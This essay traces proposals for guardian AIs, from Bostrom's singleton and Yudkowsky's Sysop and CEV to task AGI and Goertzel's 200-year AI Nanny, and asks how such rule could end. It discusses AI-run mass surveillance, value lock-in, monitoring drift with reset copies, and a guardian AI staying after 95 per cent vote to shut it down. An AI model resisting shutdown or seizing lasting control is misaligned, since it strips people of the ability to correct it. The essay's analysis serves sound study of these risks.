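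A singleton would not have to be especially intelligent to have a very long future. In the book, Bostrom defined a "wise singleton sustainability threshold". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for a reading group, a singleton that is patient, careful about risks to its survival and free of opponents is above this threshold if its abilities would let it eventually take over much of the accessible universe. Human intelligence appears to be enough to meet the threshold, because a singleton without rivals can take its time.

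Neither argument shows that a singleton would keep the same goals. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023), tries to address this. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It says little about how likely anyone is to do so.

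They first looked at why governments have fallen. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors want something else. New technologies change what people believe, as the printing press did by helping spread Protestantism. Soldiers sometimes join the rebels. A world government run by AI would have no foreign enemies on Earth, its officials would not have to die, and its soldiers would share its goals.

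Their positive argument starts with memory. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that arose later. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds that understand its purpose and consult them about new cases. It could protect these minds from damage by keeping several copies and correcting each one to match the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. Storing the copies far apart guards against a fire or earthquake damaging them all at once.

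The next step is to build AIs that pursue the institution's goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this, but they thought a lasting institution needed only an easier version of the task, because human-level AIs would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban competing AIs, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years testing them. If the problem proved too hard, they thought AIs with the wrong goals would probably take control from humans.

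An AI with the right goals may still lose them as it learns. Copying data perfectly does not prevent this, because the change comes from the AI's own thinking. One proposed safeguard is to restore AIs frequently to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and see whether they agree. Other AIs could supervise those that have been learning for a long time.

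These checks have trouble distinguishing a corrupted mind from one that has learned something. Suppose a guardian's founders believed that no program could be conscious, and after 300 years its researchers find good evidence that some programs are. A fresh copy from year zero might reject the finding as drift. The paper acknowledges this problem and notes that a sufficiently fearful institution could forbid such research, or even halt technological progress altogether. That would make the institution more stable but also preserve its founders' mistakes. Majority votes don't protect against this either if every copy has the same mistaken belief.

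The last step is to survive disasters and enemies. The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its prospects. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years is only about 37 per cent, so the argument works only if an AI civilisation is much tougher than a human one. It might be, because the worst known asteroid strikes and eruptions kill mainly by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests, and machines with nuclear power need neither sunlight nor crops.

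The institution could guard against rebels by assigning one AI to watch each person. The authors noted that computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost some $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy at the time. The authors expected computing to become far cheaper, and a hundredfold fall in price would cut the cost to about 7 per cent of that output. They also doubted that such close surveillance would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

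Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman were most confident about storing information and resisting disruption, and less confident about keeping AIs loyal. Leaving aside alien civilisations, which might be stronger than anything from Earth, they thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. No institution has lasted nearly long enough to test this. Their argument still makes Bostrom's remark much more plausible than it was in 2005, because it explains how a singleton could keep its purpose as well as its power.

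They also argued that a lasting order might arise without anyone planning it. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually do so. At 0.1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes one half after about 700 years. A government might at first want only enough stability to get through the next few decades, then extend it by a few centuries, and so on. A temporary guardianship could become permanent in this way, through a series of extensions that each looked modest when people agreed to them.

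The same methods could preserve a promise to give up power. According to the paper, a stable institution pursues its values until something outside stops it or its values require it to stop. If those values include a 200-year limit, error correction would protect the limit along with the rest. The paper also suggests that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. So the technology would make permanent rule possible but not unavoidable, though whoever wrote the original goals would have to include a way for the rule to end.

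### A singleton can outlive its guardian

Whether a guardian that could leave but never will counts as locked in depends on the definition of lock-in. Ord's definition requires key aspects of civilisation's future to be "almost impossible to change". A Sysop might not meet it, since it could resign at any time. Finnveden preferred a definition based on predictability. In an interview quoted in *What is lock in*, a comparison of definitions, he called a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. By that definition, a guardian that is almost certain to stay is already locked in, even if it is free to leave.

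A singleton is a kind of world order, and a guardian is a system or authority that does a job within it. For example, a world parliament might appoint an AI to suppress dangerous weapons, then replace it with human inspectors after a century. The guardian would be gone, but the singleton would remain because the parliament would still have no equal. If the singleton consisted of a shared moral code, there might be no central system to switch off.

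In the institution that Finnveden and colleagues described, replacing individual AIs helps keep the order stable. Each AI serves for a while, and the institution then resets it or swaps it for a tested copy before its goals can drift. A rule that no AI may serve for more than ten years would be compatible with this arrangement and might even help the institution last a million years. To end the singleton itself, people would have to divide the highest authority among several independent powers, each able to refuse the others, and those powers could then start an arms race.

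## Guardians whose duration is left open

In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger worried that the Sysop might go wrong over such a long time, and wondered whether it could be programmed to stop ruling once everyone under its protection had reached a certain level of development. He suggested that it might even destroy itself, so that it could never threaten them.

Yudkowsky replied, "Programmed? No, not programmed." He defined a Sysop as a Friendly superintelligence that had concluded that a Sysop was best for people, and it would stop being one if it concluded the opposite. The programmers could not set an end date for the arrangement because they would not have ordered it.

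Yudkowsky expected a Sysop to stay because the dangers it was meant to prevent would not go away by themselves, but he did not make permanence part of the design. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that Sysop scenarios were "not moral primitives" but means to an end. He allowed that a Friendly AI would have to prefer independent civilisations if people who simply hated Sysops would suffer more under one than the victims of torture societies would suffer without one.

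Fehlinger's and Yudkowsky's proposals would fail in different circumstances. If everyone had reached the level of development Fehlinger requires after 5,000 years, but one person in a billion would still torture others if they could, Fehlinger's Sysop would leave and Yudkowsky's would stay. If the Sysop's judgement had gone wrong during those 5,000 years, Fehlinger's might still leave, provided the fault had not damaged its instruction to stop or its ability to tell when people were ready. Yudkowsky's would stay because it would still judge that it should.

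Fehlinger also asked whether people could leave the Sysop behind, alone, with a friend, or all together by unanimous decision. He had in mind another of Egan's novels, *Permutation City*, in which a simulated world called Elysium collapses after creatures inside it develop a theory of the universe that excludes the humans who made them. Yudkowsky called such a disaster "totally implausible". If one happened, he said, people could take a lifeboat and live without a Sysop. Torture might return, but the alternative would be extinction. He did not say whether people could leave by unanimous decision in ordinary times.

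### "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked"

On 6 December 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list to "consider the Sysop Scenario junked". He dropped it because a substantial minority of people, including some "Extropian Elders", kept imagining the Sysop as a tribal chief who hands out favours. He blamed instinct, arguing that humans expect any powerful mind to meddle because they have only dealt with human minds, which do.

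He had stopped promoting the scenario but had not concluded that it was wrong. Minutes later, he forwarded to the list a post in which Yudkowsky defended the idea against the novelist Damien Broderick, who had proposed calling such an AI a Custodian or a Steward. Yudkowsky called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". The scenario was useful because it showed that the danger of war between superhuman minds had at least one possible solution. The first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether that solution was necessary.

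The forwarded post also mentioned other kinds of protection. In Worley's "Unix Scenario", an unconscious process would enforce the rules. Michael Anissimov had discussed "ontotechnology". In Yudkowsky's example of it, the first Friendly superintelligence quietly adjusted the laws of physics so that nobody could hurt another person without consent. Yudkowsky asked what difference it made, "except to human psychology", which kind of protection people had.

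How a guardian enforces its rules could greatly affect how long it lasts. An AI that rewrote the laws of physics could leave the same day, and its rule would remain in force. Nobody could repeal the rule afterwards, whereas a Sysop that stayed could change it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave a more specific account of how an AI should make such decisions. The AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He illustrated the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is box B even though his decision is box A.

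For harder questions, the AI would model how people's views would develop if they had more knowledge, more time to think and more contact with one another. It would keep track of three things:

- "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's eventual wish is.
- "Muddle" is how far the wish contradicts itself.
- "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today.

The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this would not be a simple majority vote. If the results were too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

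Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) an "initial dynamic" because it was mainly meant to find out what should replace it. The AI would work out what code humanity would want it to run, and the answer might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a legislature, a constitution or something else. If the extrapolation showed that people would not want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky did not expect humanity to use CEV forever, and thought it would probably turn into something quite different.

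At first he wanted the AI to require more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. While writing the paper, he realised that a system that required broad agreement for every large change, though safer from day to day, would also be very hard to replace. He removed those rules from the essential design and suggested that a strong enough majority might be able to rewrite the system completely.

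For a similar reason, Yudkowsky rejected a separate AI procedure for each person's wishes. He did not want the first system to take any step that later systems could not reverse. People who began with a collective system could later choose an individual one, but those who began with an individual system would have no way to redesign the rules they all shared.

Its replacement might take such a step anyway. Yudkowsky guessed that the replacement would include a bill of rights, and that humanity might make those rights binding on every later system, "forever, even if we change our minds later".

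### From first aid to a direct vote

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny". He thought people would probably want CEV to give civilisation "emergency first aid" without doing all of humanity's work for it. When Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should not improve itself rather than rely on an outside solution, he answered that CEV would provide "a breathing space to grow up". He added that the institute's programmers and donors were human, so he would count CEV as humanity solving its own problems.

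He expected control to pass to voters gradually. A person's actual decision would always count for something, but the AI could override it if it predicted that the person would be horrified later. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions. Once Fred knows where the diamond is, for example, he asks for box B, and the AI can do as he says. When nearly everyone's decisions match their volitions on nearly every question, a direct vote gives the same answer as the extrapolation, so no separate rule would be needed to start the handover.

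The weakness of leaving the duration open is that the AI would judge when people were ready to do without it. If 95 per cent of adults voted to shut it down, and it predicted that they would bitterly regret this, it would stay. It might be right, because somebody might be planning to found a torture society the week after the shutdown. But an AI with a faulty model of human beings could make the same prediction and stay for no good reason.

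Yudkowsky would not have accepted this behaviour from a person. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought humans were too bad at extrapolating one another's wishes, and too fond of interfering, to be trusted with that power. An AI might be much better at extrapolating people's wishes, but the 95 per cent might be voting to shut this AI down because they doubt that it can do so reliably.

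### What changed between 2001 and 2004

In both proposals, one very powerful AI acts before anyone can build a dangerous rival, and the programmers do not choose the final arrangement. The Friendly AI of 2001 must work out what Friendliness requires, while the AI of 2004 must work out what humanity would want, so that people never hand their future to "an external god".

Yudkowsky also gave up the guarantee against coercion. He had once been a "'protected memory' libertarian", who ruled out even the smallest contact without consent, but he was no longer sure. He considered that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to let everyone do whatever they liked with their own computing power, including creating conscious beings to torture. The Sysop was supposed to prevent this, but Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" under CEV.

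He still refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic. He wrote that if he dared to set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He had also come to think that forbidding people from affecting each other in any way without consent would remove much of human nature, some of it good. His new design gave humanity more control over its future, including more power to choose something terrible.

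CEV also had a check that the Sysop lacked. The programmers could cancel the project before launch, but they were not allowed to adjust the outcome to suit themselves. If one definition of what humanity wanted failed, they could try perhaps two more. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted future and approve or reject it.

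The Last Judge would have a hard job, because even a good future would contain things that horrify people today. Yudkowsky pointed out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. The judge would have to tell moral progress from disaster using the system's own forecast. The judge would also check only once. After the launch, the programmers would have no special role, and the AI's own calculations would determine how long it stayed.

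Yudkowsky remained wary of speculation about the result. In 2001 he had told people to leave the Singularity blank. In 2004 he announced that SL4 subscribers who wanted to argue about what CEV would decide would have to donate to the institute, either $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

### One decisive task

Yudkowsky later decided that CEV was too difficult for a first attempt. He explained the change in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI. The article presents CEV as a possible goal for a project's second AI. He thought the first should probably be a "task AGI", which carries out particular jobs for its users.

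Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts a task AGI with a "sovereign", Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own authority. The Sysop would be a sovereign, and so would an AI running CEV. A task AGI's jobs are limited in space, time and effort. If you ask it to paint one car pink, it should paint the car and stop, not cover the planet in pink cars to make sure it succeeded. It can ask its users questions as it works, and it needs only as much power as the job requires. Yudkowsky thought this might make the alignment problem "insanely difficult" instead of "impossibly difficult".

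The job would still have to be large enough to protect humanity. AI researchers call such a job a "pivotal act", which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as a good event that settles the outcome or makes success much more likely. For example, a task AGI might upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them more than 800 years of thinking time each month to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Humans would decide what to do next, and might choose CEV.

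Whether this avoids a lasting guardian depends on the task. The AI's task ends once the fifty researchers are running, even if they don't find a solution. A task that requires force could be harder to finish. If an AI destroyed every data centre capable of training a dangerous rival, and people could rebuild them in five years, the protection would last five years. After that, the AI would have to act again or someone would have to inspect data centres indefinitely. A series of such tasks would amount to a guardianship, even if each had a clear end.

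Humans could end the arrangement, but they could also abuse it. A task AGI's users are tempted every time they give it an order, whereas a sovereign's makers are tempted mainly during development, before they have much power. Arbital suggested that a project could agree in advance to pursue CEV next and set up checks to hold whoever was later in charge to that agreement. The project would then have to give up the task AGI it had used to save the world.

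In the comments on the task AGI article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that it would soon become impractical to consult humans about every medium- or long-term decision. He preferred an AI that usually predicted what its users would say and only sometimes asked them. Yudkowsky thought it was much easier to make an AI carry out a limited job safely than to make it predict human judgement well enough for this. If Christiano was right that constant consultation would become impractical, users might gradually let predictions replace their own decisions. A task AGI could then come to resemble a small-scale CEV, based on the users' extrapolated wishes instead of humanity's.

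Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic even about limited tasks. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would settle for an AI with imperfect values if it could complete a pivotal task without a high risk of mass death, but he thought existing methods were not on course to produce one. In a note he added to the CEV article in 2023, he concluded that present-day humans probably should not try to build CEV, even if they had a long time to think about it first.

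### Yudkowsky's view in 2026

In January 2026, Yudkowsky held an online debate about the future of AI with Sandberg and two other veterans of the Extropians list, Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate, and its writer openly sides with the other three. It reports that Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project, because nobody can inspect the workings of current language models well enough to know what they will do. It mentions no proposal for a guardian AI.

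Yudkowsky instead proposed a global treaty against building superintelligence, under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count the policy as a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it led to a conventional war. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards and defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases.

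States that could enforce such a treaty everywhere would be a human guardian against one particular danger. This is a change from 2001, when Yudkowsky rejected Joy's call for relinquishment. It reflects his declining confidence that anyone can build a safe alternative more than any new confidence in governments. The guardian's duration is left open here too. Since 2023, his institute has sought an international halt that would last until people understand far better how to make such systems safe, and it has set no date for that.

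### How could outsiders tell?

A guardian with perfect judgement would need no end date, because it would leave as soon as people were better off without it. Yudkowsky's proposals of 2001 and 2004 come close to this ideal if the AI works as intended. They also offer some protection against errors the AI can detect, since CEV, the 2004 proposal, would suspend itself if it found human wishes too chaotic. They offer much less protection if the AI is confident but wrong.

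Even a small design mistake could have enormous consequences. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with finding one in a method of Bostrom's for settling disagreements between moral views. The parties negotiate, and if they fail to agree, one chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to everyone else. They would be better off with nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss this problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

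People living under a guardian could try to judge whether it is faulty by how long it has stayed. This is harder when there is a strong case for a very long guardianship. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the guardian is faulty, and that a faulty guardian would never leave. If they think a sound guardian would have had a 50 per cent chance of leaving by now, its continued presence raises the chance of a fault to about 18 per cent. If they put the chance of leaving at 90 per cent, the chance of a fault rises to about 53 per cent. But if they expect the danger to last forever, a sound guardian would stay too, and they learn nothing from its presence.

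People deciding whether they still need a guardian would do better with independent evidence about the danger itself. For example, the guardian could publish every attack it had stopped, with enough detail for people to investigate some of the cases. A dishonest superintelligence might invent convincing attacks, but people could find out if an honest one was mistaken. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted a system that would "shut up and help". He guessed that people would be harmed if a CEV argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies and start treating it as a god. People under such a system might well think for themselves, but they would have very little evidence for deciding whether they still needed it.

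## Goertzel's AI Nanny: a guardian with a 200-year term

In September 2011, Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a guardian whose mandate would end on a known date. He chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then goes away. The Nanny would hold off the Singularity for up to 200 years while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to reach it.

Goertzel came to the idea reluctantly. He described himself as a rebel who hated bosses, agreed with critics that the plan was odious, and admitted at 44 that he wouldn't have written the essay at 22. He wanted people to think about how a Nanny might work and to come up with something less unpleasant if they could, but he wasn't asking anyone to start building one.

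Goertzel was not satisfied with other futurists' suggestions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", or giving up only the most dangerous technologies. Goertzel thought somebody would have to enforce this, and that enforcement would get harder as destructive tools became cheaper. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected machines to displace humanity and encouraged people to see this as desirable. He didn't think people could keep up by merging with machines, because a grain of sand could in theory compute far more than the whole human race, so the human part of any hybrid would soon be irrelevant. Goertzel liked Yudkowsky's proposal for Friendly AI much better, but he thought nobody had any idea how to build one.

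### The design

Goertzel meant his sketch to describe a broad class of systems rather than specify one. The Nanny would be a program with an explicit list of goals, and it would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems all over the world. It would also control a vast number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes.

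Its programmers would give it seven goals:

1. Avoid modifying these goals.
2. Avoid rapidly changing its own general intelligence.
3. Cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. Stop people from developing any technology that might threaten its pursuit of the other six goals.
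6. Avoid actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
7. Stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it might be misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel called this system "mildly superhuman", but he suggested it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. That gap is large enough that humans alone decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests.

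He used a similar comparison to explain how the Nanny would notice somebody secretly building a smarter rival, likening it to a friendly, intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is less reassuring for the seventh goal, which relies on people to notice that the Nanny has misread its instructions. A chimp can tell that it is hungry, but it can't follow its keeper's reasoning well enough to find the mistake that left it without food. People might likewise be able to report bad results to the Nanny without being able to say what had gone wrong.

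The third goal names another AI as the Nanny's successor, so people might go on living under a guardian after the Nanny is gone, and Goertzel set no term for the new one. He hoped for a future with a great deal of choice, in which people who preferred to remain ordinary humans could do so. He wanted to make many copies of himself, some staying roughly human and others merging with very powerful AIs. But the goal as he wrote it requires only that the successor be more intelligent than the Nanny, not that it be Friendly.

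Either one party could put a Nanny in charge without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely to do it. Goertzel thought that cooperation would become easier once world leaders saw how dangerous new technology was. When critics worried that the developers would secretly program the Nanny to obey only them, he replied that an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. He added that anyone suspected of having a secret password would risk capture and torture.

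### Five premises

Goertzel based his case on five premises:

1. It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly less difficult to create than a technology with a predictably high probability of launching a full positive Singularity.
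5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

He classed the fifth premise as normative (a judgement about what is good) and the other four as empirical. He considered none of those four certain, though he thought the fourth seemed like common sense.

Taken literally, the first premise would rule out the Nanny too, since its job is to stop some technologies from advancing. The argument makes sense if the premise means that *humans* can't halt technology by ordinary means. Yudkowsky could have accepted that, along with the claims about easy destruction and failing oversight, and still wanted a Sysop. He and Goertzel disagree about the fourth premise, which is the reason to build a Nanny before attempting a Friendly AI.

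Only the fifth premise gives a reason for the Nanny to leave. Anyone who rejects it can use the rest of the argument to support a Nanny that stays permanently. Goertzel described that possibility a few months later in an academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity occurred within the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be "motivational defeaters", meaning that humans or human-level AIs had given up trying to create one. Goertzel offered the Nanny as a plausible way for this to happen. According to the abstract, the Nanny's makers might design it to delay the Singularity until people understood it better, or to "forestall Singularity eternally".

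### The Steward of 2004

Goertzel had proposed a similar guardian with no end date seven years earlier. His *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) presented a choice between "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". The Buddha would be an AI that improved itself without limit and tried to spread joy, growth and freedom of choice through the universe. Big Brother, which he also called the "Singularity Steward", would be a stable AI ruler that kept the peace and stopped people from developing dangerous technologies.

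At the time Goertzel leaned towards the Buddha. He wanted researchers to experiment first with AIs below human level, and to build a Steward only if the experiments showed that self-improving AI was too dangerous. By 2011 he wondered whether a Nanny might be the best path available.

The Steward would have kept human life roughly as it was, with improvements such as less disease and starvation. It would have wanted to become more intelligent only if something like an alien invasion threatened it. Goertzel imagined that it might scan people's brains worldwide for murderous thoughts and for ideas about building a rival AI. In extreme cases, it might alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. He thought people could still be very happy under it, perhaps living in small city-states with others who shared their tastes and making great progress in safe subjects such as mathematics and music.

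The Steward had an end condition instead of a date. It would work with selected human scientists on slow, careful experiments, and its hard-wired code would permit a move towards a "Transcension" only if the Steward and the vast majority of humans both agreed. ("Transcension" was Goertzel's word for any fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether sudden or gradual.) Either side could therefore block the move for ever. It would not happen if 95 per cent of people wanted it but the Steward thought it too risky, or if the Steward was ready but 40 per cent of people were not, since 60 per cent is hardly a vast majority. The Nanny's fixed date prevents such a deadlock, but nobody has to be ready when the term ends.

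Goertzel was also more worried about politics in 2004. He expected that if anyone built a Steward, it would most likely be a powerful bloc pursuing its own interests. He hoped instead for a "Global Brain Mindplex", an AI that would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into better ones and return them to people. A Steward of this kind would at least have known whether the vast majority agreed with it.

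### When the 200 years are up

Goertzel called 200 "a somewhat arbitrary number inserted for convenience of discussion". When critics asked what would happen afterwards, he replied that he had no idea, and that this was the whole point of having the Nanny, because people would know much more about what was possible after two centuries of protected research.

Goertzel suggested launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years if the hard problems were still unsolved when its term ended. If anyone had thought of a better condition for ceding control by then, the new Nanny could use that instead of a date.

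This answer fits poorly with the third goal, which requires the Nanny to hand the world to a more intelligent AI by the deadline, whether or not a safe one exists. A fresh copy of the same Nanny would not be more intelligent, so its makers would have to write an exception into the original goal or have a slightly smarter Nanny ready. Goertzel didn't specify who would decide on a second term. Each extra term would also add risk. If a 200-year term has a 90 per cent chance of passing without disaster, the chance that five terms in a row do so is about 59 per cent.

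Critics also asked what would happen if researchers learned to make a self-improving Friendly AI after only 20 years. Goertzel accepted that people would have to wait another 180, and said that "a little patience is a virtue". His answer treats the 200 years as a fixed term, but the Nanny's mandate is to cede control *within* 200 years, so handing over in year 20 would satisfy it.

If the 200 years are a deadline, somebody has to judge whether the AI available in year 20 is good enough to take over, which brings back the problem of who decides when a guardian should leave. If they are a fixed term, nobody has to decide the timing, but a safe successor might go unused for 180 years. Goertzel thought the wait would do little harm, because the Nanny would have abolished involuntary death and people would be having "a pretty good time". If the Nanny had not abolished involuntary death, and people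 kept dying at the present rate of about 60 million a year, almost 11 billion would die during those 180 years.

Goertzel's least substantial answer to critics was "Oops," his entire reply to those who asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

The seventh goal offers a partial remedy, because people could tell the Nanny that it had misunderstood its instructions. But sometimes the instructions themselves are wrong. Suppose the programmers define death as the death of a biological body, and a century later millions of people are living as uploads. The Nanny lets one upload delete another. If people complain, it can correctly reply that it has interpreted the definition as its programmers meant it, and it has a strong inhibition against changing its goals. (Goertzel also conceded that the Nanny might misinterpret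 the instruction to be open-minded. He wanted people to get a feel for how it behaved before they gave it too much power.)

An end date limits how long such a mistake can last. But a flawed Nanny would decide during its term which research was too dangerous to allow, and those decisions would affect which successors were available at the end. For example, a Nanny that overlooked the deaths of uploads might leave behind a more powerful AI that also overlooked them.

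### Is a Nanny easier to build than a Friendly AI?

Goertzel thought that keeping an AI Friendly through repeated self-improvement raised very difficult philosophical and technical problems. Even if these were solved, there would still be engineering problems that nobody could yet foresee and the uncertainty of creating something so much smarter than oneself. A Nanny would stay roughly as intelligent as its makers had built it. In 2004, he had called the design of a stable Steward "a much easier problem" for the same reason.

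Goertzel still expected building a Nanny to be a huge project, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. He thought it might take a couple of decades if people really tried. He cited a survey from a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, in which a substantial group of experts thought human-level AI was possible within a few decades, with slightly superhuman AI soon after.

Turning such an AI into a Nanny would be a separate task. Goertzel thought this would be fairly straightforward for a system with explicit goals, such as OpenCog, the design he was working on. He thought it might be much harder for an AI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it represented things. He expected explicitly goal-driven systems to reach the required capability first, but so far they haven't. The most capable AIs of the 2020s are large neural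 networks that learn from data, and their developers can't read a list of goals from them. By Goertzel's test, these systems are closer to the hard case.

Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, and his co-author Anna Salamon raised the main technical objection. According to LessWrong's summary, they argued that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a Friendly AI. If so, people might as well build the Friendly AI.

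The paper suggested that a Nanny's makers would probably have to ensure that its goals survived radical self-modification. In March 2012, Goertzel complained to Muehlhauser that the paper gave no reasons for this, in a conversation published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He thought people could probably build an AI well above the human level without designing it to rewrite itself radically, in which case the problem would not arise.

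Muehlhauser agreed that the Nanny deserved several papers of its own. He based his reply on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves, because greater ability helps them achieve their goals. A Nanny might therefore rewrite itself even if nobody had designed it to. Goertzel thought the argument applied only to AIs competing with one another for resources. Muehlhauser answered in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) that he had never thought the argument required competition.

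The Nanny's second goal is supposed to block this route, but it forbids only *rapid* changes in intelligence. If intelligence could be measured on a simple scale, a Nanny that improved by 1 per cent a year would be about seven times as intelligent after 200 years, and one that improved by 2 per cent a year would be more than fifty times as intelligent. It might need some improvement to keep up with people trying to evade it. A Nanny could also build a smarter assistant without modifying itself. Its makers would have to anticipate such loopholes, so they would not escape the problem of self-improvement as completely as Goertzel suggested.

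Goertzel was still right that the Nanny avoids part of the work. If it changes little, its makers can test more or less the same system that will later rule the world, whereas the makers of a self-improving AI can test only a much earlier version. The Nanny also needs to understand less about what people value, since it leaves most of their lives alone. A Friendly AI redesigning civilisation would need to know how much people care about art or friendship, but a Nanny wouldn't, as long as it didn't interfere with either.

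But testing has limits, because a Nanny that behaves well in a laboratory might still misuse a global army of robots. A mistake about what it should prevent could be catastrophic. For example, if it decided that any large computer threatened its other goals, it might shut down computers that hospitals and power grids depend on. It would have to interpret "threaten" about as sensibly as a person would, and getting an AI to do this reliably is much of what makes Friendly AI hard.

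Goertzel and the institute also disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be. He used the term "Scary Idea" for the claim that a superhuman AI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its makers had based it on a careful theory of Friendliness. In the first dialogue, he recalled that Salamon had made this claim in a guest lecture to his students in 2010. When he asked her why, she argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be Friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI benevolent-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it carefully and integrate it into society. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

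The fourth premise depends heavily on whether the Scary Idea is true. If it is, it applies to the Nanny as well, since the Nanny is a superhuman AI, and its makers would need a careful theory of Friendliness before they switched it on. If caring upbringing and decent goals are enough for any AI, a self-improving one might be safe too, and there would be much less reason to hold it back for 200 years. The premise is most useful if there is a period when people know enough to make a mildly superhuman AI safe but not enough to trust one that keeps improving. That is a reasonable guess, but Goertzel gave little evidence that such a period would come, or last long enough for anyone to build a Nanny.

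A Nanny would also not remove the need to build a Friendly AI afterwards. Let *f* be the chance of succeeding with a Friendly AI straight away, *q* the chance that a Nanny works as intended, and *r* the chance of succeeding with a Friendly AI after 200 years of research. If a failed Nanny is as bad as a failed Friendly AI, the Nanny is worth building for this purpose only if *q* × *r* is greater than *f*. With *f* at 10 per cent, *q* at 40 per cent and *r* at 60 per cent, the Nanny raises the chance of success from 10 to 24 per cent. If Muehlhauser and Salamon were right and *q* is only 15 per cent, the chance with a Nanny is 9 per cent, slightly lower than without one.

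Waiting can't raise *r* to certainty if there is no way to guarantee that an AI will be friendly. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought that a guarantee was unlikely to be possible for advanced AI. They denied, however, that the only alternatives were holding back AI development and "plunging recklessly into the complete unknown". Without a guarantee, people living under a Nanny would have to decide how much risk to accept, and after 200 years of safety they might be less willing to accept any.

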